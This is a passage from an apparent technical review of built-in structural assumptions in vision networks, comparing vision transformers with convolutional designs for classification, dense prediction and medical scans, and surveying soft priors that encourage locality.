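Removing built-in structure can help small networks. A standard vision transformer alternates two kinds of layer, attention and a small fully connected network. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, merged these into one kind that can do the work of either, which gives the network fewer fixed assumptions. The merged network was significantly more accurate than the standard one when each had about 20 million parameters, but the difference became marginal as the networks grew towards 300 million. This is the reverse of what we would expect if every restriction helped small models. The alternation fixes how a network divides its parameters, and a poor division hurts small networks most. Unlike locality, which is true of most photographs, the alternation reflects no fact about images,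 so there is no reason to expect it to help small models. Even locality has exceptions. Walton (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the example of a QR code, whose neighbouring pixels do not help to predict one another.

Training large transformers on ImageNet alone is now routine, although in 2020 ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base when trained on its 1.3 million images. *Growing to See* (2026) trains a ViT-Large/16 on ImageNet with a public, label-free recipe from DINOv3, a family of networks that turn images into features for other systems to use. The network has to produce consistent features for two large and eight small crops of the same photograph. This teaches it that moving or enlarging the frame should not change what it recognises, so the training objective supplies much of the knowledge that convolution and pooling would otherwise provide.

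*DINOv3* (2025) also shows which architectures the strongest encoders used as of August 2025. It distills its largest model, a vision transformer with about seven billion parameters, into two families of smaller networks, one of transformers and one of ConvNeXts. Distilling a transformer into ConvNeXts reverses the direction in DeiT, where a convolutional teacher improved a transformer. *DINOv3* reports that its family of models clearly outperforms other collections of encoders on dense prediction and does about as well as the best of them on classification.

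The smaller ConvNeXts remain in use. In February 2026, for example, *NeXt2Former-CD* compared DINOv3's transformers and ConvNeXts for detecting changes in satellite images and chose a ConvNeXt. Transformers dominate at the largest scale, but the equal-compute results give little reason to think this is because they are more accurate on photographs. Smith and colleagues mention a practical reason, which is that transformers can use similar components for several kinds of data, such as images and text.

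## Labelling every pixel with vision transformers

A plain vision transformer shrinks the image only once, when cutting it into patches, and keeps its feature map the same size through the last layer. Ranftl, Bochkovskiy and Koltun argued in *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* (2021) that this suits tasks that need an output at every pixel. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps partly to get context, but a transformer has global context from the first layer, so it does not need to.

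The argument against using a plain vision transformer to label pixels is that it reduces resolution severely in its first layer. Patches 16 pixels wide give an output stride of 16 from the start, so the decoder lacks the finer early maps available in a U-Net, as well as coarser maps for large objects. But embedding a patch need not lose detail as pooling does. A 16×16 patch of a colour image contains 768 numbers, and ViT-Base turns it into a vector of 768 numbers, so the first layer can in principle keep every pixel value. ViT-Small has only 384 numbers per patch and cannot. Whether the detail survives the later layers depends on training. Researchers disagreed about whether training could be relied on for this, or whether the network needed convolutional parts to supply local detail and maps at several scales.

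### Adding convolutional parts

Ranftl and colleagues added a convolutional decoder. Their network, DPT, takes the patch vectors from four layers, arranges each set into a grid, resizes the grids to four resolutions and merges them step by step. One version, DPT-Hybrid, runs a ResNet-50 on the image before the transformer and passes two of the ResNet's early maps to the decoder.

DPT learned to estimate depth from 1.4 million images and was tested on six datasets not used in training. DPT-Hybrid's average error was 23 percent lower than that of MiDaS, the best previous convolutional network, and DPT-Large's was 28 percent lower. Retraining MiDaS on the same images lowered its error by about 10 percent, so the larger training set explains less than half of the gain. DPT-Large took 35 milliseconds per image and MiDaS 32, although DPT-Large has three times as many parameters.

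The added ResNet helped when there was less data. In a test with about 41,000 training images, DPT-Hybrid had an error of 0.078, compared with 0.082 for a plain ViT-Base with about as many parameters. On ADE20K, DPT-Hybrid reached an mIoU of 49.0, while the best convolutional network reached 48.4 and DPT-Large, which has no ResNet, reached 47.6. Ranftl and colleagues think DPT-Large did worse because ADE20K is much smaller than their depth collection.

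Chen, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Adapter for Dense Predictions*, left the transformer as it was and ran a small convolutional network, the adapter, beside it. The adapter produces maps at strides of 8, 16 and 32. At four points, attention layers add information from these maps to the patch vectors and then update the maps from those vectors. A learned multiplier on the added information starts at zero, so at first the pretrained transformer works as before.

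Each part of the adapter improved object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A ViT-Small without the adapter had an average precision of 40.2. Adding the convolutional features directly raised it to 41.6, adding them through attention instead raised it to 42.6, and also building maps at several scales raised it to 44.7. The complete adapter increased the number of parameters from 43.8 to 47.8 million.

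Larger transformers did not consistently gain less from the adapter, so size alone did not replace its convolutional parts. In detection, after a longer training schedule, the adapter added 5.8 points to ViT-Tiny, 4.2 to ViT-Small and 3.8 to ViT-Large, which also had more pretraining. In segmentation on ADE20K, with the same decoder for every model, it added 0.9 points to ViT-Tiny, 1.6 to ViT-Small and 2.7 to ViT-Base, all pretrained only on ImageNet.

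### Removing most of them for detection

Li, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection*, took the opposite approach. Their detector, ViTDet, uses only the transformer's last map. It enlarges or shrinks that map with a few simple layers to get strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32. The table compares this design's average precision on COCO with that of the usual feature pyramid, which also connects maps from earlier layers.

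| Maps given to the detector | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Last map only, stride 16 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Usual pyramid from four stages | 50.3 | 54.4 |
| Simple pyramid from the last map | 51.2 | 54.6 |

Using several scales adds 3.4 points, but drawing on earlier layers adds nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from detecting large objects on coarse maps and small ones on fine maps. If so, the assumption that matters here is about object size, and the last map already contains the detail that a finer map needs.

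ViTDet also tests the argument for global context. A 1024×1024 image has 4,096 patches, and comparing every pair in every layer takes a lot of memory. Li and colleagues therefore restricted attention to windows of 14×14 patches in most layers, which brings back a form of locality to save computation. They compared several ways of passing information between windows in the 24-layer ViT-Large.

| Layers that connect the windows | Average precision | Training memory | Time per image |
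|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 1× | 1× |
| First 4 layers global | 52.9 | not given | not given |
| Last 4 layers global | 54.3 | not given | not given |
| 4 global layers, evenly spaced | 54.6 | 1.39× | 1.16× |
| 4 small convolutional blocks, evenly spaced | 54.6 | 1.05× | 1.04× |
| All 24 layers global | 55.1 | 3.34× | 1.86× |

Using global attention in only the first four layers gave no benefit, while using it in only the last four gave most of the benefit. Dense prediction therefore seems to need global context, but not from the start. A few convolutions did as well as global attention because each one only has to carry information across the edge of a window, and attention then spreads it through the next window. However, the transformer had used global attention in every layer during pretraining, so the test shows only what it needed during fine-tuning.

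The results depended heavily on pretraining. ViT-Large scored 50.0 from random weights, 49.6 after supervised pretraining on ImageNet, and 50.6 after supervised pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21k. Pretraining it on ImageNet alone as a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled images, gave 54.6. Chen and colleagues found ViTDet 3 points behind their adapter on ViT-Large, but they had pretrained both networks with ImageNet-21k labels, which explains most of the disagreement.

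Masked pretraining also complicates the comparison with networks that shrink their maps in stages. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, ViT-Large scored 55.6 and MViTv2-L, a transformer with such stages, scored 53.6, but only ViT-Large had masked pretraining. Giving MViTv2-L a simple version of it cut the gap from 2.0 points to 0.7. The plain design was still faster at the largest size, taking 189 milliseconds per image compared with 338 for MViTv2-H.

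### Removing them for segmentation

In *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model*, Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) started from a leading segmentation system that combined the convolutional adapter with Mask2Former. Mask2Former has a pixel decoder, which merges the maps at different scales, and a transformer decoder, which uses up to 200 learned vectors called queries. Each query predicts the class and outline of one segment of the image. The researchers removed the system's parts one after another and measured performance on COCO by panoptic quality, a score that rewards both labelling regions correctly and separating individual objects.

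| Version, each without the parts removed above it | Panoptic quality | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with ViT-Large | 57.1 | 29 |
| Convolutional adapter removed | 56.7 | 36 |
| Pixel decoder removed | 56.9 | 61 |
| Maps at several scales removed | 56.7 | 64 |
| Transformer decoder removed | 56.2 | 61 |
| Masked attention removed (EoMT) | 56.0 | 128 |

The last version, the Encoder-only Mask Transformer or EoMT, feeds the queries into the last four layers of the transformer alongside the patches. It loses 1.1 points and is more than four times as fast. It does only 19 percent less arithmetic, and Kerssies and colleagues attribute most of the speedup to software and hardware that run plain transformers efficiently. EoMT still uses a few convolutions to enlarge the final map to a stride of 4 before it draws the outlines.

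Masked attention, the last part removed, lets each query attend only to the region currently predicted as its segment. A network trained without this restriction scored 53.2, and one trained with it but tested without it scored 27.4. EoMT starts training with the restriction and gradually drops it, which gives 56.0. The restriction therefore helped during training but was not needed at test time if it had been phased out gradually.

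The cost of removing everything depended on the size and pretraining of the transformer.

| Transformer | Pretraining | Full system | EoMT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | DINOv2 | 50.5 | 44.7 | 5.8 |
| Base | DINOv2 | 54.4 | 50.6 | 3.8 |
| Large | DINOv2 | 57.1 | 56.0 | 1.1 |
| Giant | DINOv2 | 57.7 | 57.0 | 0.7 |
| Large | EVA-02 | 56.7 | 55.5 | 1.2 |
| Large | ImageNet-21k labels | 53.9 | 50.0 | 3.9 |
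| Large | ImageNet labels | 50.4 | 44.3 | 6.1 |

Both trends fit the view that built-in assumptions matter less as data and capacity grow, as they do in classification. But the training objective also changes down the table. DINOv2 and EVA-02 learn partly by predicting hidden patches, which trains the network to represent each patch well, whereas ImageNet labels describe whole images. ViTDet's result with masked pretraining on ImageNet's 1.3 million images suggests that the objective matters at least as much as the number of images.

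At a given speed, the plain design was more accurate. EoMT with ViT-Large scored 56.0 at 128 images per second, while the full system with the smaller ViT-Base scored 54.4 at 32. On Cityscapes, EoMT reached an mIoU of 84.2, compared with 84.5 for the full system and 83.6 for the best ConvNeXt-based system in the comparison. The advantage of DINOv2 was clearer on street scenes unlike those in the training set. EoMT scored 77.2 on these scenes, while a Swin-based system pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 69.4.

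The loss in accuracy is larger on small objects than in the overall scores. In a separate test of outlining individual objects, replacing the full system with EoMT lowered average precision from 73.2 to 72.2 for large objects, from 53.4 to 51.0 for medium ones and from 23.4 to 20.3 for small ones. The relative drop was 13 percent for small objects and about 1 percent for large ones. This is what one would expect if a map of 16-pixel patches is too coarse for small objects and pretraining did not fully make up for it.

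According to *VidEoMT* (2026), an encoder-only model can also segment video, without the separate components that earlier systems needed to track objects from frame to frame. The model was much more efficient than those systems and had competitive accuracy.

### How small a patch can be

Cutting an image into patches itself assumes locality, because the network treats the pixels in each patch as a unit. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption by treating every pixel as its own patch and letting the network learn the position embeddings from scratch. The network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours, though it still uses the same weights for every pixel.

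They compared it with transformers that used 2×2 patches, on small images to keep the computation manageable. Accuracy rose from 83.7 to 86.4 percent for ViT-Small on CIFAR-100, and from 75.6 to 76.9 percent for ViT-Large on ImageNet. The error in depth estimation on indoor scenes fell from 0.80 to 0.72. However, the assumption they removed was already weak, since a 2×2 patch groups only four pixels.

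A second experiment kept the 16×16 patches but swapped pixels around the image before cutting it up, using the same swaps for every image. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.8 to 80.5 percent after 10,000 swaps and to 57.6 percent after 25,000, when nearly every pixel had moved. Removing the position embeddings lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the swaps lowered accuracy so much because they also undermined weight sharing, as in the shuffling tests on convolutional networks.

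Smaller patches help only if the image stays the same size. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the number of patches fixed, so that smaller patches meant a smaller image, accuracy eventually fell. They think this is why the benefit went unnoticed for years.

*Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to full-size images. Cutting an image of H×W pixels into patches p pixels wide gives HW/p² patches. Attention compares every pair of patches, so the number of comparisons grows as 1/p⁴, and halving the patch width gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many comparisons. For the longest sequences, Wang and colleagues therefore used Adventurer, a Mamba-based network whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches. The table shows results for the version with about 100 million parameters on 224×224 ImageNet images and on ADE20K,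 where a single linear layer replaces the decoder.

| Patch width in pixels | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 82.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| ADE20K mIoU | 44.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.8 | not tested |
| GPU-hours per pass over ImageNet | 0.45 | 1.76 | 6.86 | 27.45 | 115.08 |

Every reduction in patch width helped, but the gains shrank quickly. Going from 16 to 8 pixels gave 1.3 of the 2 points gained on ImageNet for four times the computation, and the remaining 0.7 points took 65 times more. For a standard transformer, Wang and colleagues estimated 968 GPU-hours per pass at a patch width of one pixel, compared with 0.36 at 16.

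In segmentation, a decoder called UperNet raised the mIoU of a network with 16-pixel patches from 44.0 to 45.7. A network with 8-pixel patches and no decoder scored 45.5, and one with 4-pixel patches scored 46.3. Much of the decoder's benefit therefore seems to come from making up for the coarse map that large patches produce. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of patch size, because the networks with smaller patches had also learned better features during pretraining.

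Smaller patches give the network both more detail and a longer sequence. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues kept a transformer's 16-pixel patches and lengthened the sequence by interpolating between the patch vectors. Going from 64 to 1,024 vectors this way raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while reaching the same length with smaller patches raised it by 4.2 points. The gain therefore comes from the detail that larger patches lose. The vector for a large patch could in principle keep all the pixel values, but training evidently does not make full use of that capacity.

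### Patch features that decay in training

Pretraining can replace convolutional parts only if it produces good features for each patch, and more training does not guarantee this. DINOv3's largest model learned from 1.689 billion images, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). It was trained by distillation, with a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. According to *DINOv3*, the patch features of large models collapse during long training because learning to understand the whole image can conflict with keeping the patch-level feature map accurate. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) describes the collapse as the vectors for different patches becoming similar.

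The remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a term to the training objective. For each image, it computes the similarity between every pair of patch vectors. With 196 patches, this gives a 196 × 196 table called a Gram matrix. The term penalises the student when its table differs from that of an earlier teacher, saved before the patch features deteriorated. The vectors themselves can still change, for example by all rotating together, which leaves the similarities the same. Training can therefore keep improving the representation of the whole image while the relations between patches stay close to those of the earlier teacher.

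Applied after about one million training steps, this procedure repaired DINOv3's patch features and made them much better than DINOv2's. It also works on a smaller scale. *HERO* (2026) describes a model for tissue-sample images that was first trained normally, then for another 20,000 steps with the Gram term. The anchor was the teacher from step 200,000, which received the images at higher resolution and without colour changes to give a cleaner target.

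Gram anchoring only preserves structure that the network has already learned from images, and does not specify which patches are neighbours, so it does not build locality into the network. A network with small convolutional filters is less prone to losing that structure, because each of its units depends mainly on a limited part of the image. Experiments in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) suggest that the effects of Gram anchoring vary. In ViT-Base, anchoring to a model trained with the original DINO method made it much easier to match the same point across different views, with mixed effects on how well the features preserved local appearance. In ViT-Large, it helped preserve appearance in the deep layers but did not consistently help matching.

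### Three-dimensional medical scans

Convolution has kept its lead longest in segmenting organs and tumours in 3D medical scans. The standard system is nnU-Net (2018), which automatically adapts a U-Net to each dataset. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) compared it with newer designs, including transformers, under equal conditions. Convolutional U-Nets still performed best, and most methods from the preceding years failed to beat the 2018 baseline. The paper attributes the earlier reports of progress to widespread lax testing, such as comparisons with weak baselines.

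Scans favour built-in assumptions more than photographs do. Labelled collections are small, and networks often start from random weights because there has been no equivalent of a billion pretraining images. These conditions resemble the bottom row of the EoMT table, where removing the convolutional parts reduced accuracy the most. A three-dimensional patch 16 voxels wide also contains 4,096 values, far more than the 768 in a ViT-Base vector, so the first layer has to discard detail that it could keep in a photograph.

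Transformers have since caught up in at least one comparison. *Primus* (2025) presents a transformer for such scans, trained within the nnU-Net framework so that it had the same data handling as the convolutional networks. The paper also tests the final design on five datasets not used during development. The second version, Primus V2, matched the best convolutional networks, while earlier transformers lagged behind. Adding parameters to the first version helped little. Its average score over nine datasets rose from 78.8 with 24 million parameters to 79.1 with 93 million, and stayed there with 147 million.

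## Assumptions that the data can override

A convolution gives zero probability to every weight matrix that breaks locality or weight sharing. A soft prior also favours weights that respect these assumptions, but it leaves all other weights possible, so enough data can override it. In the crossover example, an estimate that pulled each position's value partway towards the common mean had about half the error of either full sharing or no sharing.

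Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes the most direct way to soften a convolution. Take a fully connected layer with a weight W(p, q) from each position q to each position p, and add a penalty to the training objective. One way to write it is

λ₁ · Σ W(p, q)² for pairs outside the window + λ₂ · Σ (W(p, q) − K(q − p))² for pairs inside it

where K(q − p) is the average of all the weights with the same offset. If λ₁ and λ₂ are very large, the layer becomes a convolution, and if they are zero, it is an ordinary fully connected layer. In between, training breaks an assumption only where doing so reduces the error by more than the penalty. Wilson calls this a naive method, and it would have to store every weight of the fully connected layer.

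### Starting as a convolution

Starting weights can also encode a preference. A convolutional network is a special case of a fully connected one, so researchers can convert it to a fully connected network at any point in training and then let all the weights change. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) did this with a three-layer convolutional network that reached about 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They saved copies during its 150 passes through the data, converted each copy, and trained it for another 100 passes without the convolutional constraints.

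An ordinary fully connected network of the same shape reached 57.5 percent accuracy. A convolutional network converted to a fully connected one before any training, when its filters were still random, reached about 62.5 percent, so the pattern of zeros and repeated values helped even as a starting point. Networks converted after about 20 passes through the training data did best and slightly exceeded the fully trained convolutional network. Those converted late stayed at its level, because they already fitted the training data and further training changed them little.

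The freed networks did not move far from convolution. Weights outside the original windows never made up more than 8 percent of the L2 norm of all the weights, compared with about 97 percent in an ordinary fully connected network. These weights were useless on their own but raised accuracy when combined with the local ones. Some formed silhouettes of whole objects, which suggests that they acted as rough templates. The stray long-range connections in Deza and colleagues' work had also grown in training.

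The conversion greatly increases the number of weights. A 3×3 convolution that turns a 32×32 colour image into 64 maps of the same size has 1,728 weights, while its fully connected equivalent has 201 million. For this reason, d'Ascoli and colleagues call their method highly impractical.

An attention layer can connect any two positions without storing a weight for each pair. With nine heads, it can reproduce a 3×3 convolution if each head attends to a different position in the window. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) uses this to build a vision transformer that starts out close to a convolutional network. Each head gives a patch at offset δ the positional score −α‖δ − Δ‖², where Δ is the head's preferred offset and α sets how sharply it focuses. With α = 1, a patch one step from the preferred position gets 37 percent as much attention as the patch at that position, and a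 patch three steps away gets about 0.01 percent as much.

A gate then mixes this positional attention with ordinary attention, which depends on the patches' contents:

A = (1 − σ(λ)) · softmax(content scores) + σ(λ) · softmax(positional scores)

Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and σ maps the learned number λ to the range from 0 to 1. Each head has its own λ, which starts at 1, so position initially determines σ(1) ≈ 73 percent of the attention. Training can then change the gate σ(λ), the focus and the preferred offset. When the researchers instead added the two scores before a single softmax, the large positional scores outweighed the content scores. The network learned quickly at first but ended up less accurate.

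They replaced the attention in the first 10 of the 12 layers of DeiT, the transformer trained on ImageNet alone, and compared the modified model with the original on subsets of ImageNet. They made more passes over the smaller subsets to keep the total number of images processed the same.

| Share of ImageNet | DeiT-Small | ConViT-Small | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | 13.0 |
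| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 11.6 |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 1.5 |

ConViT-Small has 27 million parameters and DeiT-Small has 22 million, so size may explain part of the lead. Between the 86-million-parameter versions trained on all of ImageNet, ConViT led DeiT by only 0.6 points.

The convolutional start also accounted for only part of the gain. In a test on somewhat larger networks trained with 10 percent of ImageNet, the plain transformer reached 47.8 percent accuracy. Adding positional attention alone raised this to 54.6 percent, and adding the convolutional start and the learned gates as well raised it to 59.7 percent.

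The gate values show that the share of attention based on position fell during training. It reached about zero in layers 6 to 10, where the data overrode the preference, but some heads in the first five layers kept relying on position.

### Penalising connections

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, tested a much more general preference, for few connections of any kind. At each training update, the method, β-LASSO, moves every weight towards zero by the same small amount, proportional to a constant λ, and then sets to zero any weight whose magnitude is below βλ. With λ = 0.00001 and β = 50, for example, the threshold is 0.0005. Only weights that the data keep pushing away from zero survive. The method doesn't use the layout of an image, so shuffling the pixels the same way in every image would not change its results.

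Neyshabur started from a small network with one convolutional layer and two fully connected ones, and made versions in which the first layer was locally or fully connected. All of them trained for 4,000 passes.

| First layer | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 138 | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Locally connected | 147 | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
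| Fully connected | 256 | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |
| Fully connected, β-LASSO | 256 | 85.2% | 59.6% | 94.1% |

On CIFAR-10, β-LASSO closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the fully connected network and the convolutional one. The surviving weights in the first layer were local and fewer than in the locally connected version. They also skipped pixels within each neighbourhood, which widened the filters without adding weights, much like dilation.

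The network learned locality but not weight sharing. Neyshabur's theoretical bound suggests that pushing weights towards equal values helps only if the pattern of sharing is simple, and Neyshabur left that for future work. Weight sharing made little difference in this network, since the locally connected version was about a point less accurate than the convolutional one on CIFAR-10 and slightly more accurate on SVHN. Pogodin and colleagues' deeper networks lost much more accuracy without it.

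### A free path beside the constrained one

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, split each layer's weight matrix into a sum, W = A + B. A must be a convolution, and B can be any matrix. The training objective adds a penalty, which *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) also writes out for this method:

‖A‖²/(2σ_a²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_b²)

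Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights in A, and σ_a is usually much larger than σ_b. In some of Finzi and colleagues' physics experiments, σ_a² was 100,000 and σ_b² was 1, so the penalty on weights in the free path was 100,000 times the penalty on weights of the same size in the constrained path. The network therefore uses B only to fit what A cannot.

The preference for convolution remains even if σ_a² and σ_b² are equal. The free path can also produce convolutions, so weight patterns that a convolution allows have a total prior variance of σ_a² + σ_b², while all others have only σ_b². In the physics experiments, accuracy depended little on the exact values of the variances, as long as σ_a² was large enough for the model to fit the data.

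Finzi and colleagues tested the method on photographs, which suit convolution, and on four small tables of numbers. They arranged each table's columns into a grid and treated it as an image, although neighbouring cells were unrelated, so convolution was a poor fit.

| Task | Fully connected | Soft convolution | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (error, %) | 37.61 | 12.62 | 12.03 |
| Energy (squared error) | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
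| Fertility (squared error) | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| Pendulum (squared error) | 4.65 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Wine (squared error) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

On photographs, softening the assumption made the result 0.6 points worse. On three of the four tabular datasets, the soft network's result was between those of the other two networks. Finzi and colleagues say that the soft network performs similarly to whichever network has the right structure, but its error on the energy task was nearly twice that of the fully connected network. Results on that task varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise.

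A soft prior should help most when an assumption is nearly true, and the physics experiments tested this on a swinging double pendulum. When the pendulum had exact rotational symmetry, the soft network matched a network with the symmetry built in. When wind broke the symmetry slightly, the soft network did better than both that network and an unconstrained one.

Inception, a network that Google researchers introduced in 2014, applies a similar idea to pooling. Each of its layers runs filters of several widths and a max pooling step in parallel on the same input, then stacks the results as separate channels. The next layer can use the pooled channels where exact position is irrelevant and the others where it matters. In the corner example from Goodfellow and colleagues, the unpooled channels would still hold the positions of the two edges. Inception has no penalty on the unpooled path, so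 how much it favors pooling depends only on the number of channels of each kind and on training. Its accuracy is weak evidence of whether offering both kinds of channel helps, because the paths differ in filter width as well as in pooling.

### Teaching the assumption

*IBIT* (Giri, 2025) gives each attention layer of a transformer a mask that multiplies the attention between every pair of patches. Before the transformer trains on images, gradient descent fits the mask to a bell curve centred on each patch, so that it favours nearby patches. The mask then keeps changing with the rest of the network during training.

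For the usual 196 patches, a full mask would have 38,416 entries. Giri shifts the mask's rows so that the neighbourhoods line up, so it can approximate the mask as a product of two thin matrices. To imitate a 3×3 filter, the two matrices need 9 × 196 entries each, or 3,528 in total. Because the mask multiplies the attention, it also scales the updates to the attention weights, and the weights between nearby patches get larger updates.

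Giri's 6-million-parameter transformer reached 74.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with a published 72.2 percent for DeiT and 73.1 percent for ConViT at the same size. But Giri had also turned off CutMix, one of the augmentations in DeiT's recipe. With CutMix on, the masks raised accuracy only from 71.5 percent, in Giri's reproduction of DeiT, to 72.2 percent. There is no plain DeiT trained without CutMix for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 2 points depends on the masks.

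A convolutional teacher can also pass on its assumptions. DeiT learned from such a teacher's answers, while Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, make the student match the teacher's feature maps position by position. They argue that locality is a fact about which positions are neighbours, so a method that averages or flattens the maps discards what the student needs. Their training procedure has four steps:

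1. A weighted average combines the student's features from all its layers, and the result is resized to the teacher's grid. The procedure learns the weights.
2. Two small modules emphasise the most informative channels and positions.
3. An attention layer lets each position draw on the teacher's map, while every vector keeps its place on the grid.
4. The objective adds the squared differences between the teacher's map and the outputs of steps 1 and 3, at every position.

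After training, the teacher and the extra modules are discarded, so the finished transformer is no slower than before.

Training with a ResNet-56 teacher raised a small DeiT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 65.1 to 82.4 percent, although the teacher reached only 70.4 percent. When Choi and colleagues shuffled the positions in the teacher's maps in one fixed random order and repeated the training, the student reached 68.4 percent, so about four-fifths of the gain depended on the maps' spatial layout. On a set of tissue images, the teacher was less accurate than the untaught student, at 77.2 percent against 82.0, yet the taught student reached 86.4 percent, so it was not simply copying the teacher's answers.

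The benefit was largest when data were scarce. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the same small DeiT. Its first column differs slightly from the figure above because it comes from separate runs.

| Share of training images | No teacher | Best earlier method | Grid-preserving method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.0% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 74.9% | 76.9% |
| 100% | 64.7% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

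Choi and colleagues tested the method only on datasets with 100,000 training images or fewer, so their results don't show whether it would help a transformer trained on all of ImageNet.

### Changing the training images

Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, found that augmentation can make attention local without changing the network or its starting weights. They trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters from scratch on CIFAR-100, cutting each image into an 8×8 grid of patches. They measured how far each head attends on average, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, which is 9.9 patch widths. The table gives this distance for the most local head under every combination of three training methods. AutoAugment applies a learned set of distortions, and label smoothing makes the target labels slightly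 less certain.

| Added to basic training | Accuracy | Distance of most local head |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 0.316 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.315 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.254 |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.6% | 0.210 |
| CutMix | 55.1% | 0.021 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 55.1% | 0.024 |
| CutMix and AutoAugment | 60.3% | 0.009 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 |

The distance was at most 0.024 for every combination with CutMix and at least 0.210 for every combination without it. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the network to classify an image from part of it, so training favors early layers that extract information from small areas.

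However, locality did not explain the accuracy, since the model trained with only AutoAugment kept its attention spread out and was as accurate as the one trained with only CutMix. The head with an attention distance of 0.008 attends almost only to its own patch, because that distance is less than a tenth of a patch width. This is closer to a 1×1 filter than to a 3×3 filter, which combines neighbours.

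The effect may not carry over to other settings. With the full set of methods, the distance fell only from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained each network once, so they could not measure how much the distances vary between runs.

Giri claims the opposite, that CutMix hinders a network from forming such biases. But the two studies measured different things. Giri measured the accuracy of a network whose masks already made it local, and such a network may gain little from CutMix's pressure towards locality. Giri also lists no Mixup in the settings for the final network, so CutMix may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

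### Wilson's argument and the costs

Wilson argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because a flexible model with the right preferences can do as well on small datasets and better on large ones. The simplest example is fitting a curve with a degree-15 polynomial and a penalty γʲ·w_j² on the coefficient w_j of xʲ. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁵ is penalised 16,384 times as heavily as an equal one on x, so the fit uses high powers only when the data require them. Across three kinds of data and a range of sample sizes, this polynomial matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial.

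A theorem supports the argument. If P(h) is the prior probability of the model h that training finds, and error rates run from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound depends on the prior probability of the chosen model, not on how many other models were possible. A soft prior might put half its probability on convolutional networks and spread the other half over all networks. Compared with a purely convolutional prior, this at most halves P(h) for any convolutional network, which adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to log(1/P(h)). If the convolutional prior needed 10,000 bits to single out the trained network, log(1/P(h)) would rise from 6,931 to 6,932 nats. The soft prior therefore barely loosens the bound when the convolutional assumption is true. If the assumption is false, a purely convolutional prior gives the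 right network zero probability, so the bound provides no guarantee for that network.

Hard constraints can also make training more difficult. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) cites work in which symmetric networks trained less well than relaxed ones even though the best solution was symmetric. According to *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025), relaxed models seem to have a small advantage over perfectly symmetric ones. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports that imposing full symmetry on pretrained vision models lowered their classification and segmentation scores.

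The theorem does not account for the computation that soft priors require, which is the main objection to them. Finzi and colleagues' free path needs as many weights as a fully connected layer, and β-LASSO's implementation saved no memory or time by setting weights to zero. Wilson points out that larger networks often end up simpler, in that they can be compressed further after training, but they still have to be trained. Soft priors need much less computation with attention, but they still slow the model. At 86 million parameters, ConViT processed 141 images per second, compared with 187 for DeiT. Using a convolutional network as a teacher confines the extra computation to training.

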